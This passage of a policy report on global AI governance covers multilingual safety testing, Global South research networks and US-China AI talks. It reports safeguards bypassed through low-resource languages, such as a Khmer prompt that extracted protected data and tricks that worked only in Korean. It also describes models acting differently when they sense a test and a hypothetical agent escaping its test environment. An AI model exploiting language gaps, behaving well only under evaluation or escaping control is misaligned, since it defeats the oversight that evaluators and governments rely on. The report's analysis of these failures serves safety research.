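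Other remedies address one priority without helping the other, and here countries do disagree about priorities. Restrictions on chips or open-weight models might reduce catastrophic risk while making it harder for a university in Lagos to build AI systems. Spending on AI advice for farmers may be worthwhile, but it will not make a frontier model easier to control. A government that says both priorities matter still has to decide what to do in these cases, and governments on either side rarely explain in their official statements how they would.

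### Where the larger split lies

The results of the Geneva session seem to reflect governments' priorities more than anyone else's. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises the four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs identified: AI can help development if countries weigh its risks, gaps in infrastructure and skills persist, human rights (especially children's) need protection, and nobody can govern AI alone. Catastrophic risk is not among them. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles out the protection of children as a recurring theme. That theme is also popular with the G7 and belongs to neither side of the supposed divide between catastrophic risk and development.

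Five coalitions contributed to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* on Geneva. The report stressed inequality and human rights, and it didn't call for a focus on catastrophe either. When groups like these ranked safety first, many probably meant protection from harm in general. So participants in the consultation differed mainly over whether they wanted more AI or safer AI, and much less over whether present or future dangers matter more.

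Scientific assessments may be narrowing the disagreement over the risks themselves. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw different forums converging on a shared list, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel's reports. The list includes deepfake harassment, job losses, cyberattacks and biosecurity. Agreeing on how to rank these risks is harder, and governments have reasons to rank them differently from campaigners.

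One reason is that ministers, unlike campaign groups, can lose elections over growth and jobs, for example if a data centre goes to a neighbouring country. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Dialogue, gives another reason in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), saying that developing countries fear AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up once they fall behind. In the same set of interviews, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, warns that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Both men describe a loss that nobody could undo, and a government can reasonably fear both.

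Disagreement about which AI risks matter most seems larger between governments and other groups than between rich and poor countries. The evidence is only moderately strong, because the consultation's results may not show differences between countries and survey respondents never ranked the dangers. But South Korea's concern with access to AI's benefits suggests that a country's wealth is a poor predictor of its official position.

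If this is right, the effect of widening the debate depends on who joins it. More government delegations would probably push the agenda further toward capacity-building. Researchers, unions and civil society groups from the same countries would be more likely to push it toward safety, even those from countries usually assumed not to be worried.

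## What safety research misses without more countries and languages

Advocates of a wider debate expect people from more countries to notice dangers that others overlook. Testers can check part of this claim by giving a model the same requests in several languages, or by asking experts in different countries which answers are harmful. The results mostly support the claim for harms tied to language and culture, though some of the differences found are modest. They provide very little evidence about catastrophic risk.

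### Why safeguards can weaken outside English

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, much of it English. They then teach it to refuse dangerous requests using examples of good and bad answers, also mostly in English. Only some of this training carries over to other languages. The training may have covered fewer ways to express an idea in Bengali or Khmer, so the model may fail to recognise a request that it would refuse in English. It may also recognise the request but give an answer that is part refusal and part help.

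*All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found all of them much less safe in other languages than in English. Bengali, Hindi and Japanese had the worst results, which the paper links to the small share of these languages in the training data.

Those models are long out of date, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) saw a similar problem in 2026. It invited people from 14 Asian countries to try to make simulated apps reveal protected data. One participant needed about 65 minutes and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but the same app revealed the data immediately in Khmer, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). IMDA suspects that the app did not recognize that several Khmer expressions all referred to the protected data. This example involves only one person and one app, so it doesn't show how common the problem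 is.

Safety tests can have the same blind spot as the models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares them with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated these devices mostly on light-skinned people. Hospitals had used them for decades when a 2020 study found that they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The calibration was sound for the people sampled but could not reveal a fault that affected only others.

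### The safety institutes' joint tests

In February 2025, government institutes from eight countries and the EU tested two open-weight models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the models into ignoring their safeguards. Native speakers checked the translations and graded the answers. Kenya's institute, for example, handled Kiswahili, and Canada's handled Cantonese and Farsi.

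On average, the reviewers accepted 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. They were weakest at resisting trickery, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Japanese has far more written material online than Kiswahili, so scarce data is probably not the whole explanation.

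In one example, a model was asked in English and in Korean whether someone could get an AI system to ignore copyright restrictions. In English, it answered that this was unlikely and suggested some legal alternatives. In Korean, it answered that this could work, then warned that it was illegal and very risky. A reviewer who read only the English answer would have had no reason to worry.

The Korean team found 127 cases in which a trick worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. Reading Korean was not always enough to grade an answer. On one prompt, a reviewer had to know Korean law to see that one model's answer agreed with it and the other's did not.

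Local knowledge can also prevent false alarms. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt was not a valid test there.

### How human and automated judgements compared

Because human grading is slow and expensive, testers often use another AI model to grade the answers. In the joint test, that model's grades differed from the human reviewers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages.

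| Language | Answers on which human and automated judgements differed |
|---|---|
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

The automated judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. It also made more basic mistakes, such as failing to recognise a Kiswahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

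The four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and one reviewer might grade the same answer differently on a second reading. Part of the gap between the human and automated grades therefore comes from answers that were hard to grade.

In July 2025, the institutes tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, in nine languages on tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The agents were slightly safer in English overall, but this was true of only one of the two models. No language was consistently safer across the different kinds of task, which is evidence against a simple rule that English is always safest.

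Automated judging was less reliable for agents. Depending on the language, one automated judge's assessments differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If developers replace human reviewers with automated ones to save money, they will probably get their least reliable results in languages like these.

### Bias that experts found in nine Asian countries

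In late 2024, IMDA and Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit, ran an exercise that depended more on cultural knowledge than on translation. They brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. The countries included China and India, neither of which belongs to the network of safety institutes.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) explains that the experts first agreed on which stereotypes mattered most in each country. The shared list had nine categories, such as gender, religion and geography. India's experts added caste, and South Korea's added physical appearance. The experts then questioned four models in English and a regional language, posing as ordinary users.

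They submitted 2,209 answers as biased, and trained reviewers confirmed 1,335 of them (60%). A single prompt was enough in 86% of the confirmed cases. Flattering questions, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. The question about the richest city has a factual answer, so some confirmed cases may be fairly mild. A later online round with 308 people had a similar confirmation rate (1,887 of 3,104).

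About 69% of the confirmed cases from the first round were in regional languages. This does not prove that the models were more biased in those languages, because the experts may have been more fluent in them or tried more prompts in them. For example, if they entered 2.3 times as many prompts in regional languages as in English, the models failed at the same rate in both. The experts also earned points for finding bias, so the totals don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

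The exercise is better evidence that outsiders overlook whole categories of harm. A tester who has never thought about caste would leave it off a list of harms, however many languages the test covered.

### A smaller test in Indian and African languages

Gaikwad compared languages more directly by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the same 75 harmful requests in English and five other languages. None of the English answers was unsafe.

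| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% |
| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% |

Most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. If a request were equally likely to produce an unsafe answer in English and in Swahili, the probability of all eight failures being in Swahili would be 1 in 256. For Tagalog's five failures, it would be 1 in 32.

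The grading is a bigger problem, because Gaikwad used software to translate the requests and another AI model to grade the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba results. The automated judge in the institutes' test made mistakes in Kiswahili, so Gaikwad's grading model may also have marked some safe answers as unsafe and missed some unsafe ones.

Gaikwad also dropped 25 requests about copyright from the results. The model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics, which made it look safer in Yoruba. So a low rate of harmful answers in a language can simply mean that the model is bad at that language.

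Gaikwad also cites UbuntuGuard, a 2026 benchmark for African languages. It uses questions written by 155 African experts, which avoids some of the problems of translating questions from English. Its results suggest that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in African languages.

### Loss of control and weapons

None of these tests reported separate results on weapons of mass destruction, and none tested whether people could lose control of a model. The institutes measured how well agents solved hacking exercises but did not compare languages in that part of the test. The tests also used older or smaller models, so they are a poor guide to the frontier models of late 2026.

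The results may still be relevant to weapons. A model that is worse at refusing ordinary criminal requests in Swahili may also be worse at refusing dangerous biological ones, unless its developer has added separate protection. A dangerous answer in any language could harm people anywhere. But a model that writes poor Swahili might also give less useful instructions, so researchers would have to test the biological risk directly.

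Language could also affect efforts to prevent loss of control. One way to supervise a model is to monitor the reasoning it writes down before it acts. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites research that found this monitoring becomes less reliable across different languages. The paper examines whether models act differently when being tested, using 199 harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages. If a model behaved well only during tests, a good safety result would not show that it was safe to use.

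The institutes saw hints of this in their tests of agents. In English, one model showed signs of recognising a simulation at least twice and the other at least five times. Seah and colleagues did not count such cases in every language.

Testing models in more languages could therefore make tests for loss of control more thorough. That is a reason to involve people who speak those languages, but it does not show that they know more than other researchers about how a model might escape control.

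### Could developers just hire translators?

Developers can solve at least some of these problems without an international forum by paying native speakers to check prompts and grade answers, which was most of Kenya's work in the first joint test. Developers also seem to have improved without a global agreement. Gaikwad contrasts the small model's failure rate of about 9% with the 79% that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, although the two tests differed too much to show how large the improvement was.

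However, a translator could get every sentence right and have no reason to mention a fault that isn't in the words. At the launch of a research network in New Delhi, Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub described a farming service that gives women advice in a male-sounding voice. The voice itself could make matters worse in a community with a lot of violence against women.

A company could hire local experts instead and let them decide what to test. That would answer much of the criticism, but the company would still choose which languages to pay for and which results to publish. Chair said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on 50. Companies have little commercial reason to test in the smaller ones. Amir Banifatemi, who is responsible for AI ethics and safety at the technology company Cognizant, said, "There is no penalty of not being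 safe." Both spoke at the launch recorded in dig.watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026).

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue for public testing partly because developers' own teams tend to favour the developers' categories of harm. Some of these researchers helped organise the Singapore exercise, so they have an interest in promoting the method, but India's addition of caste supports their point.

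International testing does not guarantee independence either. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks in the test of agents, but there is no record that it ran any models, and Singapore's tools scored the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that Canada had no documented role in running models either, so a country's wealth does not fully explain its role in testing.

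Adan and colleagues also examined twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings. Only two gave African researchers a high degree of independence, and in both the researchers controlled the design, computing resources and funding. Control and independence are partly linked by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The finding still suggests that a country benefits much less from taking part in a joint exercise if it cannot run its own tests.

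Testers can gain that ability without a treaty. Gaikwad's test took about two hours on a laptop. An international group is more useful for sharing methods, so a regulator in one country can rely on results from another. It can also publish findings that a company might prefer to keep private.

### The New Delhi network and similar groups

The Global South AI Safety Research Network, which its founders also call the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026. Its founding partners are:

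- Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group
- the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras
- the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa
- ITS Rio in Brazil
- the International Innovation Corps

The network announced five projects for its first year. It plans to build benchmarks in several languages, classify AI harms related to gender, and write guidance for governments that buy AI. It also plans to develop methods for evaluating AI, starting with its effects on jobs, and to test whether AI tools help doctors. Companies promised multilingual testing at the same summit, and the benchmarks could help outsiders check whether they do it. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said at the launch that her company had made that promise.

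None of the speakers named a funder. Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission offered the government's support without giving an amount. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, said there was not enough money for safety work and worried that too many similar networks were competing for the same donors.

So far, the network has mostly done advocacy and planning. It asked for independent evaluation and local safety infrastructure in a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue, and it helped convene a meeting of 180 people in Geneva in July (Global Network Initiative, *Report Launch*, 2026). It also hopes to publish a Global South AI Safety Report before the next AI summit, in Switzerland in 2027 (Digital Futures Lab, *Issue #32*, 2026). The benchmarks will be a better test of whether the network can find problems that developers miss.

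Several comparable groups already exist. The Global Centre on AI Governance runs the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The hub studies technical safety and works with community organisations to record AI harms to women and girls. Canada's development research agency and the British foreign ministry fund the hub. The centre also provides the secretariat for the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, which connects officials from five African countries, India and Indonesia.

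In Southeast Asia, Singapore does much of this work through IMDA's exercises and SEA-LION, a family of models that supports 13 regional languages. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) calls its attention to linguistic and cultural diversity a "bright spot". Singapore can fund this work itself, while the African hub depends on foreign donors who could change their priorities or stop paying.

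## Can the United States and China discuss AI safety while they compete?

China is not in the network of safety institutes that tested models together in 2025, and it did not take part in the tests. The United States and China, which build most frontier models, therefore have to discuss safety elsewhere. Since 2024 their governments have produced a statement on nuclear weapons, an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents and, according to one side, an understanding on military decisions, none of which limits what developers may build.

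### Official talks from Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically about AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say it failed because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

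Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The two sides still describe it differently. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it focused on military uses of AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing lists technical risks and global governance as its topics in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The Biden administration never held a second round.

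In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-sentence statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander note that neither country made its own restraint depend on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce a policy that each already thought sensible. The statement includes no way to check compliance. It also doesn't cover AI in the systems used to warn leaders of incoming missiles, so a president could keep full control of the decision and still act on a false alarm generated by AI.

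The next push came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. No Chinese institution was included, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. A month later, in Beijing, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors".

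In September, the Hong Kong business daily 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit a few days later.

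*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical texts that the two governments published. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

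### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should coordinate to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), from Reuters).

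Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published by the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described the next exchange as scheduled for that month. It is therefore unclear whether the November round took place. The presidents certainly talked about AI, but they also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran in the same hour, so they could not have discussed testing methods much.

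The military understanding is also hard to interpret. Bessent first referred to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions" and later to launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would seem to require a person to approve each target that an autonomous drone selects. The last would let a commander approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines. Xinhua's account doesn't mention the understanding, so for now it rests on one official's description.

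### How an incident channel could work

The two governments have agreed to a channel for AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how it will operate. Most of the available detail comes from suggestions. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the fullest list of these suggestions and draws on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators.

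| Question | What the governments have settled | What others have proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | "AI incidents", with no public definition | A shared scale of risk, including a definition of serious loss of control |
| Who receives the message? | Nothing public | A permanently staffed office on each side, as the United States and the Soviet Union set up for nuclear risks |
| How fast? | Nothing public | A fixed deadline |
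| What must it contain? | Nothing public | An agreed list of information to share |
| What if a side stays silent? | Nothing public | Some consequence for failing to report |

(The staffed office is a precedent from 1987 and not part of the Chinese commentary.)

Suppose an AI agent escapes a California company's test environment and starts breaking into servers, some of them in China. Runaway agents have already attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Bessent blamed OpenAI's management. In this case, the California company would tell the American government, which would alert the Chinese government if it judged the case serious enough. To make the warning useful, American officials would identify the servers the agent was using, explain how to block it and say that nobody had ordered the attack. They would not need to share the model or reveal how the company trained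 it.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that governments may struggle to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that this uncertainty could make a crisis worse.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much a warning could help. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They expect the United States to send a warning after 80% of accidents, but also after 20% of deliberate attacks, as a cover story. A warning should then lower their estimate to about 10%, while the absence of one should raise it to about 63%.

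So silence looks hostile when both sides trust the channel. That is dangerous if the government is silent because the company hasn't noticed the escape or hasn't told anyone. If the American government actually learned of only half as many accidents, and so sent warnings after 40% of accidents, silence should raise the estimate to only about 36%. Each side therefore needs to know how well the other monitors its companies.

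In the United States that monitoring is patchy. The federal framework for frontier models is voluntary. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An escaped agent could spread widely in 15 days. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the Chinese commentator that the state could try out cooperation before the federal government was ready. A state cannot run a hotline between two militaries, but California could at least supply faster reports.

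A government might also decide not to report an accident, because a warning can expose a weakness in a valuable model or reveal that the model exists. Even if it does send a warning, the other side may not answer. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had phone lines for such occasions. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which might help if a cyber incident began to look like the start of a war.

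Abiri argues that the channel has a more basic limitation, which is that it is only useful once something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That would do much more to guard against an irreversible accident, but the American government would have to accept duties for its companies that it has so far avoided.

### Scientists and former officials

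Unofficial talks started well before the official ones. Brookings and Tsinghua have run a Track II dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. They have published research reports and three papers on terminology. Agreeing on terms is slow, but it helps to prevent misunderstandings over words such as *ānquán*, which can mean either "safety" or "security".

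The International Dialogues on AI Safety concentrate more on frontier AI. They bring together Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, and their statements have covered progressively more of what a safety agreement would need:

- **Ditchley Park, England, October 2023:** governments should register the most advanced models, and developers should spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.
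- **Beijing, March 2024:** no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its developers, or help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks.
- **Venice, September 2024:** countries should prepare together for AI emergencies and fund research on verifying each other's safety claims.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** developers should show that their systems are safe before deployment, and governments should agree on red lines that others can verify.

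Governments later took steps similar to those Xiao and Sun had proposed, but this does not prove that these meetings led to them. Before Trump's May visit, Xiao wrote an essay calling for better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussion of testing. By November the governments had agreed to improve communication about incidents, and Bessent was promising discussion of testing. Sun suggested extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons in a collection published five months before Bessent announced an understanding on military AI in general.

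But the order of events is weak evidence that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue influenced officials, because many other people had the same ideas. The industry analyst Paul Triolo had proposed a crisis mechanism, and OpenAI called for secure channels between governments just before the September summit. The shock of Mythos also gave both leaders a reason to act even without advice from a think tank. And officials arrived in Geneva so badly prepared, after nearly five years of the dialogue, that it seems unlikely to have had much influence on them.

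There may never be clear evidence that ideas from the dialogues influenced either government. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the dialogue, says it is valuable partly because it lets governments consider ideas with "total deniability". An official who borrows an idea has no reason to say where it came from. The dialogues probably helped more modestly, by giving each side people who already understood the other's concerns when their governments decided to talk.

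### Which safety topics rivals can share

Discussing safety with a rival can also help the rival. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They ask whether joint work on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities in general, strengthen the rival, expose sensitive information or let the rival do harm, for example by tampering with shared software. They consider verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations, and conclude that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

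The same questions give a rough ranking of topics that people have raised for the US-China talks, from least to most risky.

| Topic | What a rival could learn or gain |
|---|---|
| Definitions and grades of risk | Very little |
| General procedures for testing a model | Little, if each side leaves out the results for its own models |
| Research on verification | Little from the research, though later inspections could expose chips or data |
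| Warnings about incidents | That a system failed, and perhaps how |
| Methods for controlling AI and making it follow instructions | Possibly better commercial and military systems |
| Detailed tests for biological weapons or cyberattacks | A guide to dangerous abilities and to gaps in a model's safeguards |
| Access to unreleased models | Their abilities and weaknesses |

Verification should be a high priority because it addresses the distrust directly. If the United States could confirm, without seeing the model, that a Chinese company had run a required test, it would not have to rely on the company's word. The methods are still immature, and a government that fears espionage will hesitate to let a foreign verification device into its data centres. But researchers from both countries can work on the methods together long before anyone installs a device.

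MacCarthy and Schonander are less worried about the middle of this list. They want officials to share techniques for alignment (making models do what people intend) and for keeping models inside secure environments. Safety is hard to separate from capability here. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it also turned language models into successful products. A technique that stops an agent from ignoring its instructions would also make a military agent more useful. The two countries could still cooperate, since both would be safer if neither lost control of its models, and researchers publish many of these techniques anyway. But because of this overlap, someone has to examine each technique separately.

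### Chips and copied models

American export controls give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that safety is a pretext for holding China back. The United States published its rule on renting computing power abroad only days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best that Chinese buyers could get with a licence. On 24 November, Caixin reported that the United States had added Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, to its export-control blacklist.

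MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks altogether. So does Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who favours tighter controls. He argues that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". In November, the presidents discussed AI safety within days of the new restrictions, which partly supports his argument. The technical exchange would be a better test, but nobody has shown that it went ahead.

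AI and trade are hard to separate in practice because the same officials negotiate both, and the AI dialogue began as part of the trade consultations. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If each round has to produce something to announce, negotiators may spend their time on farm trade instead of AI.

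Export controls also make verification harder. Verifying a cap on training runs would probably require tracking chips, but in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained hidden ways to locate or disable them. Nvidia denied that they did. Chinese officials may suspect sabotage in chip features that American officials regard as safeguards.

American companies, for their part, complain that Chinese developers copy their models through distillation. A developer sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can transfer abilities without a copy of the original. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for the same purpose.

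Distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards. But a company that defends against it by blocking users in China and hiding its model's reasoning also makes the model harder for honest Chinese safety researchers to study. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Triolo, who calls Chinese access to the most advanced American models "politically radioactive", and they would leave it off the agenda. That is realistic, but it means that Chinese researchers cannot test the models they may have most reason to worry about.

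### Do talks buy time for a rival?

People who oppose talks fear that negotiating would weaken the United States in the AI race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Opponents argue that if the United States is ahead, a delay helps China more. Chinese negotiators could draw out the discussions, learn how American companies test their models and encourage American politicians to demand a slowdown, while Chinese developers catch up. Nobody could be sure that Beijing was keeping its side of a bargain. Bessent leads the talks but holds a version of this view, since he regards the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

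Chinese officials could make a similar case against Washington. Almost all Chinese models are open-weight, so an American proposal to restrict open-weight models on safety grounds would damage the main way Chinese companies win users abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against making such a proposal.

They answer both suspicions by proposing that the two governments stop treating the talks as a bargain. Under what Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a "parallel" approach, each government describes the risks it sees and what it does about them, then acts as it thinks best. Because neither government has to wait for the other, neither can gain by stalling.

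This answers the objection well for the talks held so far. Nothing the two governments have announced since 2024 requires an American company to delay a model, and Washington has kept tightening its chip controls. China can have gained at most some information and prestige.

However, talks that require no commitments cannot restrain anyone. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Exchanging testing methods would do little to reassure him, because he would need some assurance that Chinese developers were slowing down too. That would require an agreement with limits and a way to check them. McGuire wants the talks to aim for something like this, with constraints on China's development and "modest" ones on American capabilities. Beijing seems unlikely to accept such openly lopsided terms.

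The argument about buying time therefore becomes stronger as the talks become more ambitious. It is a weak objection to a hotline or a shared definition of loss of control, but it would be a serious objection to a pause that only one side could verify. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, thinks that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". It makes sense to start with the narrow exchanges, which require little of either side, and to develop verification in case the two governments later want a more ambitious agreement.

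### Rules written by two powers

Other countries have reason to want these talks to succeed, because a war that began with a misread cyberattack would harm people far beyond the United States and China. They also have some reason to worry about success. If the two governments decide which risks are serious and how to test for them, companies elsewhere may have to follow standards that their own governments never discussed. Edelman reports that poorer countries already feel they are "receivers, not givers" of the rules on AI.

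Chinese participants deny any such plan. Sun insists that cooperation between the two countries is not meant to create a "G2". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough to govern AI globally, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated that the UN should be the main channel. 玉渊谭天 also wants the talks to let more countries be heard, but doesn't explain how a meeting of two governments would do that.

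An agreement between the United States and China could leave other countries at risk, even if both governments mean well. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked hospitals in Kenya as well as banks in China, the agreement's incident channel would warn only China. The two governments could fix this fairly easily by passing technical warnings on to other countries' computer security teams, without sharing anything more sensitive. They could also publish the definitions and test procedures they agree on, so that other governments could criticise them before they became standards.

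Sun would ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, and then take it to the UN. MacCarthy and Schonander think the wider dialogue could grow into a network of specialised regulators, which would make no binding rules. Under either proposal, other countries would join after the United States and China had chosen the subject and the terms. That is reasonable for a hotline, which connects only two governments, but harder to defend for safety tests on models that people everywhere use.

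## What keeps countries from taking part and being heard

Governments outside the talks between the United States and China can still try to influence AI rules at the summits and the UN, where invitations have become fairly easy to get. About 100 people attended the Bletchley summit in 2023. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the New Delhi summit was the first in the series open to people without an invitation and recorded 600,000 participants. The UN invited all 193 members to the Global Dialogue in July 2026. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the event counts delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 members sent none. Hosts still pick the guests only at smaller forums, as France did when it chose five partner countries for the G7 summit.

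Most countries and civil society groups drop out after being invited. Some can't get visas or spare the staff. Others attend but find that the host has already settled the agenda and the text.

### African governments at the New Delhi summit

Nalwoga, of the African policy group CIPESA, counted 11 African countries among those that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The final list from India's Ministry of External Affairs has 12: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. Even with the extra country, only about 22% of Africa's 54 states endorsed the declaration, compared with 56% of UN members elsewhere.

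Nalwoga suspects that India consulted Africans too little or that the agenda didn't match their priorities. Attendance may also matter. Only two African heads of state came (from Mauritius and Seychelles), along with ministers from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. Five of those six countries endorsed the declaration, but only seven of the other 48 African countries did.

Paying for more travel would not necessarily have produced more signatures, because a government that cares about a summit is more likely both to send a minister and to sign. Signing also doesn't always require a trip. Two of WAICO's African members signed its agreement through diplomats already posted to China, which is an inexpensive option if the host allows it.

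A few African governments had a larger role. Rwanda co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital, so it could influence one of the seven pillars before the leaders arrived.

### Visas, dates and languages

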